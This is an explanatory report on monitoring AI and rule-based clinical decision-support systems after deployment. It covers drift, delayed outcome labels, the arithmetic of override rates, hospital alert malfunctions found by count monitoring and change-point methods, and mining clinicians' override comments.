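# Monitoring AI decision support in use: how changing conditions, heavy caseloads and human overrides affect its quality

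## What can degrade after launch, and what can be measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation, a score or an alert to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may get worse, banks to judge loan applications, and child-welfare agencies to choose which reports of neglect to investigate. Developers normally test a system on records of past cases before launch. After launch, the cases change, and so do the habits of the people who read the recommendations. As a result, the system's advice can get worse even if it did well in testing, and people can make worse decisions even when the advice is sound. Monitoring means taking measurements while the system is in use, so that someone notices these problems.

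### One patient, from record to outcome

ASTP, the US government's office for health technology policy, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. One use it names is predicting which patients will soon be back in hospital, which is an easy example to follow.

Suppose a hospital sends 40 patients home each day. On the morning of discharge, software reads each patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier stays. A statistical model uses this information to compute the probability that the patient will return within 30 days. For one patient the probability is 34%, which is above the hospital's cut-off of 25%, so the software recommends a home visit. A discharge nurse reads the recommendation and either books the visit or decides against it, perhaps because she knows that the patient's daughter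 is a doctor and lives next door. Deciding against the visit is an override, a term that covers any decision to reject, change or ignore what the system recommends. Thirty days later the hospital knows whether the patient came back. This fact is called the outcome label, and the hospital can use it to judge the recommendation.

The label doesn't always show whether a recommendation was right. If the nurse books the visit and the patient stays well, the visit may have worked or may have been unnecessary, and the record is the same in either case. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, includes this among the reasons monitors lack the ground truth they need: labels arrive late, never arrive, or are lost because somebody acted on the warning. The arithmetic below assumes that the hospital can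 tell right recommendations from wrong ones once the 30 days are over.

### Volume, drift and overrides

Three pressures can spoil this arrangement: an unusual volume of cases, drift, and a shift in how often people override.

In a bad flu week the hospital may discharge 80 patients a day instead of 40. If the nurse has four hours for the job, her time per patient falls from six minutes to three, and she will probably cut the checking. The model may be as accurate as before. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review of the field, makes the general point that nominally including a clinician in the process is not enough when she cannot reliably detect errors, has no time to question the outputs or receives too many of them. The number of alerts can also jump without any extra patients, for instance when someone lowers the cut-off. It can drop to zero too, and staff could easily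 mistake that for a quiet day.

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how their features relate to the outcome. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, defines feature drift as a change in P(X), the probability distribution of the inputs X. For example, a hospital opens a geriatric ward and its average patient becomes older. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y given those inputs. This could happen if the town starts a home-nursing service, and patients with the same records as last year's now return to the hospital less often. The survey also defines prediction drift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. An operator can see this symptom without knowing its cause.

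The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change, but only if the mix of patients or the relation between inputs and outcome changes, because P(Y) is the sum of P(Y | x) × P(x) over all possible inputs x. It deserves separate attention because it affects the share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value. Suppose the software consistently flags 80% of the patients who will return and 10% of those who will not. When 20% of patients return, 1,000 discharges produce 160 right alerts and 80 wrong ones, so the positive predictive value is 67%. When only 5% return, the same software produces 40 right alerts and 95 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value is 30%. Most of the alerts the nurse sees are now wrong, although the software separates the two groups as well as before. Its predicted probabilities are also too high, because the model learned them when returns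 were common. This is a loss of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Some drift is harmless. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly fall, and the monitor raises an alert. A marketing campaign may have drawn in older shoppers for a week, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or customers may be behaving as usual and someone has changed a data format upstream, in which case the data pipeline needs fixing. The statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs information from outside the model, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, to tell them apart.

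Of the types of drift that Leest and colleagues define, concept drift is the one that usually does damage. It is also the hardest to detect, because what changes is hidden until outcomes arrive. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitored it. Feature drift, which may be harmless, was among the properties the sources monitored most. Much of this difference is probably because inputs are available immediately.

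The remaining pressure comes from the users. Nurses may start accepting or rejecting recommendations at a different rate because the advice has changed, because they have stopped reading it, because new colleagues have arrived, or because a manager has complained about the cost of home visits. "High-volume override" can mean either many overrides or overrides made under a heavy caseload. Eight overrides among 40 discharges is a rate of 20%, and eight among 80 is 10%. On the day with 80 discharges, though, the nurse made each override in half the time. A monitor that counts only overrides would show eight on both days, but the hospital would need to find out why the nurse disagrees so often in the first case and whether she is still reading the advice in the second.

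### What arrives first, and what arrives too late

The hospital does not learn everything at once. In rough order of arrival, it can observe the following.

| Observation | When it is available | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the software | Within seconds | Overload or a technical failure |
| Inputs | As each record loads | Missing fields, feature drift |
| Outputs | With each recommendation | Prediction drift, a jump or collapse in alerts |
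| Overrides | Minutes or hours later | Different behaviour by the nurses, for whatever reason |
| Outcome labels | After 30 days | Errors, lost calibration, concept drift |

If the software logs when the nurse opens and closes each case, the records show her time per patient as well as her overrides. Time per patient is the most direct sign of a heavy caseload.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a way for hospitals and suppliers to meet the law's monitoring duties, and it includes all of these in some form. Technical monitoring covers latency, input drift and output distributions, while clinical monitoring covers false positives, false negatives and physicians' overrides. Published research covers the human side much less. Of the 50 studies reviewed in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 32 dealt only with technical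 performance. Four documented how often clinicians overrode alerts, with override rates from 12% to 38%. It is impossible to tell which of these rates is better without the corresponding error rates.

A monitor that relies on outcomes cannot detect a change until the outcome labels arrive. This label delay is 30 days in the example. Such a monitor can also give false alarms by chance. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, an average of four a day, and the monitor gives a warning whenever eight or more of one day's 40 turn out wrong. If patients' outcomes are independent of each other, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 24 days. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the monitor needs just under two days' worth of labels, on average, to give a warning. Raising the threshold to ten reduces false alarms to about one every 200 days, but the monitor then needs nearly four days'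 worth of labels to detect the doubled error rate.

Detection delay is the time between the start of the degradation and the monitor's first warning. Here it is roughly 32 days with the lower threshold and 34 with the higher one. Lowering the threshold therefore saves only two days, because 30 days of the delay come from waiting for labels. In those 30 days the software issues 1,200 recommendations, and about 240 of them are wrong instead of the usual 120.

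This is why operators look for earlier signals, but these bring false alarms. If the hospital compares 20 input fields with last year's records every day, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it should expect one false alarm a day on average. Leest and colleagues report that, among practitioners, tests that compare two samples alert too often, thresholds fit the domain badly, and engineers tire of the alerts. Overrides look like a better early signal because they arrive within hours and come from somebody who has seen the patient.

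### What an override rate is made of

Call the error rate *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that users override. A needless override is an override of a recommendation that was right, and *n* is the share of right recommendations that meet this fate. Every override falls on either a wrong recommendation or a right one. Wrong recommendations are a share *e* of all cases and users override *c* of them, which contributes *e* × *c*. Right ones are a share 1 − *e*, and users override *n* of those. Hence:

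override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *n*

The errors that harm patients are the missed ones, meaning wrong recommendations that the user accepts. Their share of all cases is *e* × (1 − *c*).

Now let the flu wave arrive. At the start 10% of recommendations are wrong, the nurses catch 60% of the wrong ones, and they needlessly override 5% of the right ones. Then unfamiliar patients double the error rate to 20%, and hurry halves the catch rate to 30%. Needless overrides stay at 5%. For 1,000 recommendations:

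| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong, and the nurse overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, and the nurse accepts (missed errors) | 40 | 140 |
| Right recommendations | 900 | 800 |
| Right, and the nurse overrides | 45 | 40 |
| All overrides | 105 | 100 |

The override rate falls from 10.5% to 10%. At 40 discharges a day, that is a drop from 4.2 overrides to 4.0. Nobody would notice the change, or if they did, they might conclude that the advice had improved a little. Meanwhile, missed errors rise from 4% of cases to 14%. The nurses still catch 60 errors per 1,000 cases, because there are twice as many errors and they catch half as large a share of them. Overrides fall slightly only because there are fewer correct recommendations to reject needlessly.

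The numbers are invented and chosen to cancel exactly, but the override rate can mislead even without exact cancellation. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, the override rate would have risen to 16%, a useful signal. While users behave as before, each additional percentage point of errors moves the override rate by *c* − *n* points, here 0.55. The override rate therefore responds to errors only to the extent that users can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If they override at random, *c* equals *n* and changes in the error rate don't affect the override rate. The override rate can also rise when errors do not. If needless overrides rise from 5% to 15% and everything else keeps its starting value, the override rate nearly doubles, to 19.5%, while missed errors stay at 4%. Because the override rate depends on three unknowns (the error rate, the catch rate and the rate of needless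 overrides), it cannot determine the error rate by itself. This may be why override frequency failed to detect faults when tested on hospital records.

Outcome labels help even before anyone matches them to individual overrides, because they set a minimum for missed errors. The rate of missed errors is at least the error rate minus the override rate, and equals it only if every override corrected an error. With errors at 20% and overrides at 10%, at least 10% of all cases are missed errors. To get the true figure of 14%, someone has to check, at least in a sample of cases, which recommendations the nurses overrode and which of those were wrong.

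### How organisations monitor now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 to find out what practitioners were struggling with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, combines the workshop remarks with 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure gives steady service. Human-factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. The other categories are security, compliance, and large-scale impacts on society.

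Drift and a lack of outcome labels, which engineers call "ground truth", are both listed as barriers under functionality. Workshop participants asked how to tell that a model had gone stale, and complained that they had no good reference data for measuring performance. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour caused by using the system. Heavy volume appears among the problems common to all six categories, rather than in a category of its own, as the worry that human reviewers cannot keep pace when a system grows.

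The categories are sensible, but they separate the terms of the override equation. The error rate falls under functionality, while the catch rate and the needless overrides fall under human factors. If a hospital gave each category to a separate team, one team could notice a month late that errors had doubled, while the other saw a steady override rate and reported no problem. AI 800-4 also only catalogues difficulties, mainly those of generative AI, and does not test any monitoring method. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the document, even how often to monitor is still an open question.

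The review by Naveed and colleagues is the most recent broad source of evidence on monitoring methods. Of its 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 included an offline or controlled one, and nine included an evaluation in live use. These proportions partly reflect where the reviewers looked, since 39 of the 94 sources were the websites of monitoring tools, where vendors seldom publish trials. Even so, nine is a small number for a practice that so many organisations rely on. The evaluations mostly measured technical detection and speed, and rarely measured whether monitoring helped the people using the system.

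In these sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the work of setting up the monitors and finding out what went wrong. Thirty-one sources reported difficulty tracing a fault to its origin, which was the most common complaint. Fifteen reported problems with missing or late outcome labels, and eight offered ways to address this, mainly substitute measures whose reliability is uncertain. Naveed and colleagues group everything the sources monitor into 15 properties, from data quality to regulatory compliance, but none of these is the rate at which users override the system.

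According to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site reporting on the ASTP survey, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated or monitored it after launch, and 82% said they checked its accuracy. A hospital could answer yes whether it used a daily dashboard or ran a single check in the first month. A hospital that wanted to monitor well also couldn't simply look up how to do it. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, calls for future studies on which measurements should trigger action and how to check calibration when labels are late or few.

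## Hospital alerts that stopped or surged at Brigham and Women's Hospital

The number of alerts a system issues in a given period is one of the easiest things for a hospital to monitor, because it needs no outcome labels and is available the same day. It can reveal faults like those at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where alerts malfunctioned in four different ways over about five years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced each fault to its cause and estimated how many alerts it had removed or added.

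These alerts came from rules that staff had written, not from a model trained on past cases. Each rule lists conditions, and when a patient's record meets all of them, the software shows the clinician a reminder. Such rules don't need retraining when the patients change, but they depend on drug codes, drug lists and other programs, which staff often change.

### Four faults

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often causes thyroid problems, so the Brigham's rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken it for at least a year and had not been tested for a year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still matched only 40. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records and their alerts continued, while patients who started later had the new code and got no alerts. The number of alerts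 held steady for the first year because new patients would not have qualified until they had taken the drug for a year. It then fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it.

No clinician noticed that the alert had stopped appearing for some patients. It still appeared for others, and a doctor who has forgotten a test is unlikely to notice that the reminder is missing too. Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the alert during a comparison of different vendors' systems and it failed to appear for several test patients. The team corrected the rule the next day.

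The lead-screening alert stopped much more abruptly. It reminded clinicians to order a blood lead test for two-year-olds who had no result from the previous six months. (Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children.) In 2009 someone added two conditions to the rule, one on gender and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software evaluated both conditions as false for every child, so the rule could no longer produce an alert. Someone removed the conditions in 2011. Neither edit appears in the change log, and Wright and colleagues suspect that the first was meant for a different rule.

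The other two faults produced too many alerts. During an upgrade of the record software, programmers tidied the code that processes reminders to prevent clashes between variables with the same name. They did not expect this to affect the reminders, but reminders then appeared for the wrong patients, often several times. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test.

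The last fault affected a rule that suggested antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule used an external service to identify drugs in that class. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return an empty list. The alert then appeared for patients with the disease whether or not they were taking aspirin.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Alerts issued | Alerts expected | Difference |
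|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Changed drug code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 23,519 | 33,293 | −9,774 |
| Lead test at age two | Accidental edit | 850 days | Not reported | Not reported | −176,708 |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A few days | 1,240,017 | 380,835 | +859,182 |
| Antiplatelet drugs | Failed classification service | 19 days | 94,343 | 24,751 | +69,592 |

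Users reported both surges almost immediately, although the technical teams needed several weeks to find the cause of the antiplatelet fault. This account comes from the paper's detailed case descriptions and conflicts with its methods section, which credits the alert data with finding the surges. Users reported neither drop in alerts. The team found the lead-screening gap only because the amiodarone discovery had led it to graph each of the 201 active alerts. By then the lead-screening alert had been working again for some time. The gap was obvious on the graph, especially because the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued throughout.

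A graph of all alerts combined would not have revealed the lead-screening fault. If the upgrade fault lasted about three days, the 380,835 alerts expected during it imply a normal volume of over 100,000 a day. The lead-screening fault removed about 208 a day, less than 0.2% of that volume. To detect a fault like this, a hospital has to count each rule's alerts separately.

To find the cause of the gap, the team had to restore old backup tapes and compare the versions of the lead rule, because the manual change log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and the automatic audit log was faulty.

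The Brigham was probably not unusual. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on alert performance. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey could only cover malfunctions that somebody had noticed. If most hospitals depend on user complaints, they will mostly hear about alerts that surge and may miss those that stop.

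### Estimating the missing alerts

To calculate the size of each fault, Wright and colleagues had to estimate how many alerts the rule would have produced if it had worked. They took the daily counts from before and after the fault, left out the days in between, and fitted a linear model:

expected count = *a* + *b* × day + *c* × weekend

Here "day" is the number of days since the records began, and "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The coefficient *b* allows for the usual growth in alerts over the years. The coefficient *c* is normally negative, because fewer patients come in at weekends.

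Suppose the fit gives *a* = 200, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = −150. Around day 500, the model predicts 200 + 10 = 210 alerts on a weekday and 60 on a weekend day, so a week should have 5 × 210 + 2 × 60 = 1,170 alerts. If the hospital counted only 900 that week, the fault removed about 270. Adding these differences over the whole period gives the totals in the table.

The totals assume that nothing else changed. If doctors had started to prescribe less amiodarone in 2011, the model would have counted the resulting drop in alerts as part of the fault. Wright and colleagues give no margin of error. They point out that the number of patients affected is much smaller than the number of alerts, since the same alert can appear several times for one patient. The model is also of little use during a fault, because it requires somebody to know when the fault began and uses counts from after the repair.

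### Detecting a change as it happens

A live monitor can use only the alert counts up to today. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht developed one that scores each rule every day, and tested it on the Brigham's records. The method uses five steps to search for change points, which are days when a rule's average alert count shifts.

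1. It replaces each daily count *x* with √(*x* + 0.5). Large counts vary more from day to day than small ones, and the square root evens this out.
2. Using the last 140 days, it splits the series into a weekly pattern, a slow trend and a remainder. It subtracts only the weekly pattern. The trend has to stay, because a lasting fall in alerts would show up there.
3. It takes the most recent 14 days and considers each possible change day in turn. For each, it compares two explanations of the data, one with a single average for all 14 days and one with different averages before and after the change.
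4. The likelihood of an explanation measures how probable the observed counts would be if it were true. The score for a given change day is the logarithm of the second likelihood minus the logarithm of the first. The rule's score for today is the highest of these.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor gives a warning.

A simplified calculation shows how evidence builds up. Assume that the adjusted values follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. With *m* days before the change, *k* days since, and a difference *d* between the two averages, the score is:

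*m* × *k* × *d*² / (2 × (*m* + *k*) × σ²)

Suppose σ is 1 and the average falls from 20 to 17, which corresponds to a fall from about 400 alerts a day to about 290. After one low day the score is 13 × 1 × 9 / 28, or 4.2. It rises to 7.7 after two low days and 10.6 after three, so a monitor with a threshold of 8 warns on the third day. With a threshold of 4, it would warn on the first day, but a single odd day could also trigger a warning.

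Because holidays and computer failures cause many unusual days, Liu and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability. Their better version also requires at least seven days of data before any possible change, so that it never estimates the old average from only one or two days. This doesn't delay the warning, because the requirement applies to the start of the window and new data arrive at the end.

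The test data came from 14 rules with 22 known changes over about five years, some of them faults and others edits to a rule. Liu and colleagues also took four rules without known changes and multiplied their alert counts by a fixed factor from a chosen day onwards. They compared how long several methods took to detect the changes, counting a missed change as a delay of 14 days.

*Change-Point Detection for Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Liu, Wright and colleagues, describes a second method that runs three models side by side, for normal behaviour, a single odd day and a lasting shift. It waits one extra day before scoring, because an odd day looks the same as the first day of a lasting shift. The table gives the average delay in days for both methods and the methods they were compared with.

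| Method | Known changes | Counts doubled | Counts halved | Counts up by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.01 |
| Test assuming a normal distribution | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 2.24 |
| Mann-Whitney (rank-based) test | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Likelihood ratio for Poisson counts | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.26 |
| Weekly pattern removed, then likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 1.72 |
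| Three models side by side | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.88 |

Both new methods clearly beat the older ones on large changes. When counts rise by only a fifth, no method does much better than random scores.

The reported delays make detection look faster than it would be in practice, because each figure is an average over all possible false-alarm rates, including rates that no hospital would accept. Even random scores would give short delays if the monitor could raise an alarm every other day. The second paper gives more useful figures. When the three-model method wrongly flagged 1% of normal days, its average delay on the known changes was 3.32 days. At 5%, the delay was 1.18 days. For a hospital with 201 rules, 1% means about two false alarms a day and 5% about ten. Detecting a change two days sooner would therefore add about eight false alarms every day, which doesn't seem worthwhile for most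 reminders about routine screening.

Neither paper tested a gradual fault like the amiodarone one, and both methods would probably have missed it. The expected count for that alert averages about 28 a day over the whole period. If the shortfall began after the first year and grew steadily, the daily shortfall must have increased by about 0.03 alerts each day for the missing alerts to total 9,774. Over a 14-day window, the daily count would have fallen by less than half an alert, while chance alone would make it vary by about five from one day to the next.

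### Count monitoring in other hospitals

Longer periods make slow changes easier to detect. At Oregon Health & Science University, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of counts for 226 rules, by eye and with control charts. A control chart marks a normal range around the average count. For counts of this kind, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so an alert that appears 200 times a month has a standard deviation of 14 and a range of three standard deviations from 158 to 242. The chart gives a warning if any of the following happens:

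- one count falls outside three standard deviations;
- two of three consecutive counts lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side;
- eight or more consecutive counts lie on the same side of the average;
- six or more consecutive counts steadily rise or fall.

A monthly chart of alert counts could have caught the amiodarone fault. At 28 alerts a day, the hospital would expect about 850 a month, with a standard deviation of 29. If the shortfall grew steadily, as assumed above, it would have passed three standard deviations in the fourth month of the decline, nearly two years before the demonstration. The warning might have come later, because real counts vary more and growth in patient numbers would have hidden part of the fall. The chart would also have had to use a fixed average from before the fault, since an average recalculated every few months would gradually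 fall with the counts.

One reviewer at Oregon picked out 21 suspicious rules from the graphs. After talking to analysts, pharmacists and clinicians, Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four as malfunctions, dismissed eight as expected changes and could not settle the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had previously identified any of the four malfunctions.

Three of the four malfunctions stopped or reduced alerts. A flu-vaccination alert stayed off for two winters because staff forgot to switch it back on. An alert about missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the record system retired the department code for its clinic. Alerts about the blood thinner enoxaparin fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than ten after pharmacy staff replaced the dummy drug entry that triggered them. In the fourth malfunction, an edit to a heart-disease rule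 should have reduced the number of alerts, but the number at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

The control charts worked for 154 of the 226 rules. The others had no stable period from which to calculate a normal range. Among the 154, the reviewer had found 19 suspicious, and the charts flagged 18 of them. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95%, but it measures agreement with the reviewer, and most of the reviewer's suspicions were not confirmed faults. The charts flagged 62 rules in all, and only three of those had confirmed malfunctions. More may have malfunctioned, since Kassakian and colleagues did not investigate the 44 rules that only the charts had flagged.

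Partners HealthCare, the group that then owned the Brigham, made count monitoring routine after it began moving to a commercial record system in 2015. Every week, a program fitted a forecasting formula to the daily counts of each of about 570 rules. The formula has a weight, between 0 and 1, that determines how strongly the forecast depends on recent counts. A high weight means that older counts no longer predict new ones well, so the program flagged any rule with a weight above 0.3. Between November 2016 and September 2017 it flagged 128 changes, and staff reviewed 97 of them. Five required a correction to the rule, another 63 were real changes that needed no action, 24 were false alarms, and five remained under investigation.

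In both programmes, about one warning in 20 pointed to a confirmed fault. That rate is low, but Partners had only about 12 warnings a month to review, and some of the faults would otherwise have lasted indefinitely. In one case, an outside company's web service failed and the advice on ordering scans stopped. Users saw no error message, and some may have welcomed getting fewer alerts. The program later flagged the same alert on 4 July, but only because doctors order fewer scans on a holiday.

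More recent work applies the same idea to machine-learning systems. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own image-analysis algorithms in radiology. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly email to staff with the number of times each one ran. For two algorithms, the number fell to zero. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the label that the scanner attaches to them. A change in the technical architecture had cut off the other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team repaired the routing for the first and retired the second, which already had a replacement. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves, and patients' reports were delayed in the meantime.

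A week with no runs is a clear sign that an algorithm has stopped only when the algorithm normally runs often. The two that stopped had averaged about 30 runs a week, so a week with none was almost impossible by chance. Three others average three or four. If scans arrive independently, an algorithm that averages three runs a week will have none in 5% of weeks, or two to three times a year.

Alerts can also surge when the software works as designed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff at the Mayo Clinic. One warns staff that a patient's isolation precautions don't match the infection on record, and the number of these warnings rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. The clinic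 had ended universal masking around that time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who didn't consider infection surveillance their job. The team could tell from the alert count when the problem began, but had to interview the people involved to find out why.

### Alerts that appear too slowly

An alert count can be normal even when each alert takes far too long to appear, because an alert that arrives after half a minute still adds one to the day's total. The failed scan-ordering service at Partners showed up in the counts because its alerts stopped. In a case reported in 2019, a web-based service took so long to produce its advice that it slowed down the whole record system, which may have put patients at risk.

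*The Costs and Benefits of Clinical Decision Support* (2025) measured alert delays at a US academic medical centre, using a year of alerts about whether a scan was appropriate. The median alert took 12 seconds to load, and the clinician looked at it for two seconds. Only 1% of the alerts led to a changed order, and the alerts took up 38 minutes of clinicians' time for each order changed. The short reading time may mean that the advice was poor, or that people stop caring about a message they have had to wait for. Either way, the hospital could only discover the problem by recording when the software requested each alert, when the alert appeared and when the user closed it. A monitor should also track the longest few per cent of loading times, because the median can stay the same while one busy department waits a minute for every order.

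### Rules that were wrong from the start

Count monitoring compares a rule's number of alerts with its own past numbers, so it cannot detect a mistake that was there on the first day. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, list difficulty designing and building rules correctly among the recurring problems, along with changed codes and upgrades. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions involving how a patient takes a drug. Often the rule's list of routes included some by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream. A rule meant for tablets and injections might then also produce an alert for a skin cream. If the rule had that mistake from the start, the number of alerts would be steady and too high for as long as the rule existed.

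Similarly, at the Mayo Clinic, eight of the alerts that staff overrode most often had stable counts, and staff overrode them 95% of the time on average. The most frequent, a reminder for doctors to verify the medicines a patient takes at home, appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. According to the clinic's experts, it appears when a doctor opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it. A change-point monitor would not flag this alert, because it has been equally unhelpful every week.

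Hospitals can catch some of these mistakes by comparing a rule's alert count with something other than its past counts. Partners ran new and revised rules silently for at least two weeks, recording the alerts without showing them to anyone. Staff then compared the number of alerts with the number of patients who had the relevant condition and checked a random sample of records. Of 248 rules, 92 had a fault or needed significant improvement, even though all had passed formal testing.

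If 60 randomly chosen alerts from a rule are all right, staff can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of its alerts is wrong. This is because, if 5% were wrong, the probability of 60 correct alerts in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Checking these alerts doesn't reveal missing ones. To find those, staff have to check patients who should have had an alert and didn't, or use test patients, which is how the amiodarone fault was found.

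Comparing groups of patients can also reveal missing alerts. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reported on researchers who compared alerts in office and telehealth visits. Ten of the 40 most frequent alerts never appeared in telehealth visits, partly because the software's steps differ there and some alerts did not trigger at the right moment. Total counts would not have shown this if the alerts had never worked in telehealth. The comments that clinicians type when they override an alert can also point to a mistake that has been in the rule since it was written.

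## Override rates and override comments in hospital records

Hospitals keep override comments for audits and have seldom read them for any other purpose. At Partners HealthCare, a student noticed by chance that some were furious. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether such comments could be used to identify faulty rules.

### Finding faulty rules from comments

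Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules at Partners produced at least one alert. Of these, 120 had at least ten override comments each, with 36,369 comments in all. Aaron randomly sampled up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to that logic. It counted as improvable if the logic had worked as written but left out something important in the patient's record. Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were neither. More than a quarter of all active rules were thus broken or improvable, and the true share may be higher, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer comments.

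One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when the patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant for patients whose potassium was below 3.0 or who had not had a test for 90 days. One clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The rule issued an alert whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a sample whose red blood cells had burst. After the team restricted the rule to numeric results below 3.0, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

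Another rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, in patients who used it only as eye drops. Correcting this did not significantly change the number of alerts, so alert counts would not have revealed the fault or the repair.

Few hospitals can investigate every rule, so Aaron and colleagues also tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules to put the broken or improvable ones first.

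The simplest method ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. The second scored each rule by the share of its comments containing anything from a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggest irritation. The third used a Naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each category. Aaron labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the program classified the rest.

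An invented example shows how the classifier works. Suppose 30% of the labelled comments are worth investigating, which makes the odds 30 to 70, or 0.43. If the word "already" is four times as common in those comments as in the others, a comment that contains it has odds of 0.43 × 4 = 1.7, or a probability of 63%. If the comment also contains a word that is twice as common in comments worth investigating, the odds double to 3.4 and the probability rises to 77%. The method is called naive because it multiplies these ratios as if words occurred independently.

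The table compares the rankings by the number of faulty rules in the first 20 and by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one, so a random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the first 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.5 | 0.5 |
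| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with irritated words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments that the classifier flagged | 17 | 0.738 |

Comment frequency was no better than chance overall at identifying faulty rules, and most of the first 20 rules it selected were sound. This is probably because clinicians also use the comment box to explain legitimate exceptions, and some good rules have many of them. The classifier barely improved on the word list, although it required 1,200 labelled comments. Partners used neither as a filter. The comments average only 25 characters, so staff get all of them in a daily email, with the irritated ones highlighted.

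Aaron and colleagues did not test the override rate, so their results don't show whether a high or rising rate points to a faulty rule. Comment frequency is a different measure, and it is very low for a rule that clinicians override 99% of the time without typing anything. The test also somewhat favours the two successful rankings, because Aaron and colleagues used the comments to identify faulty rules. A rule with a fault that nobody mentioned in the sample counted as sound.

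### Reading comments every day

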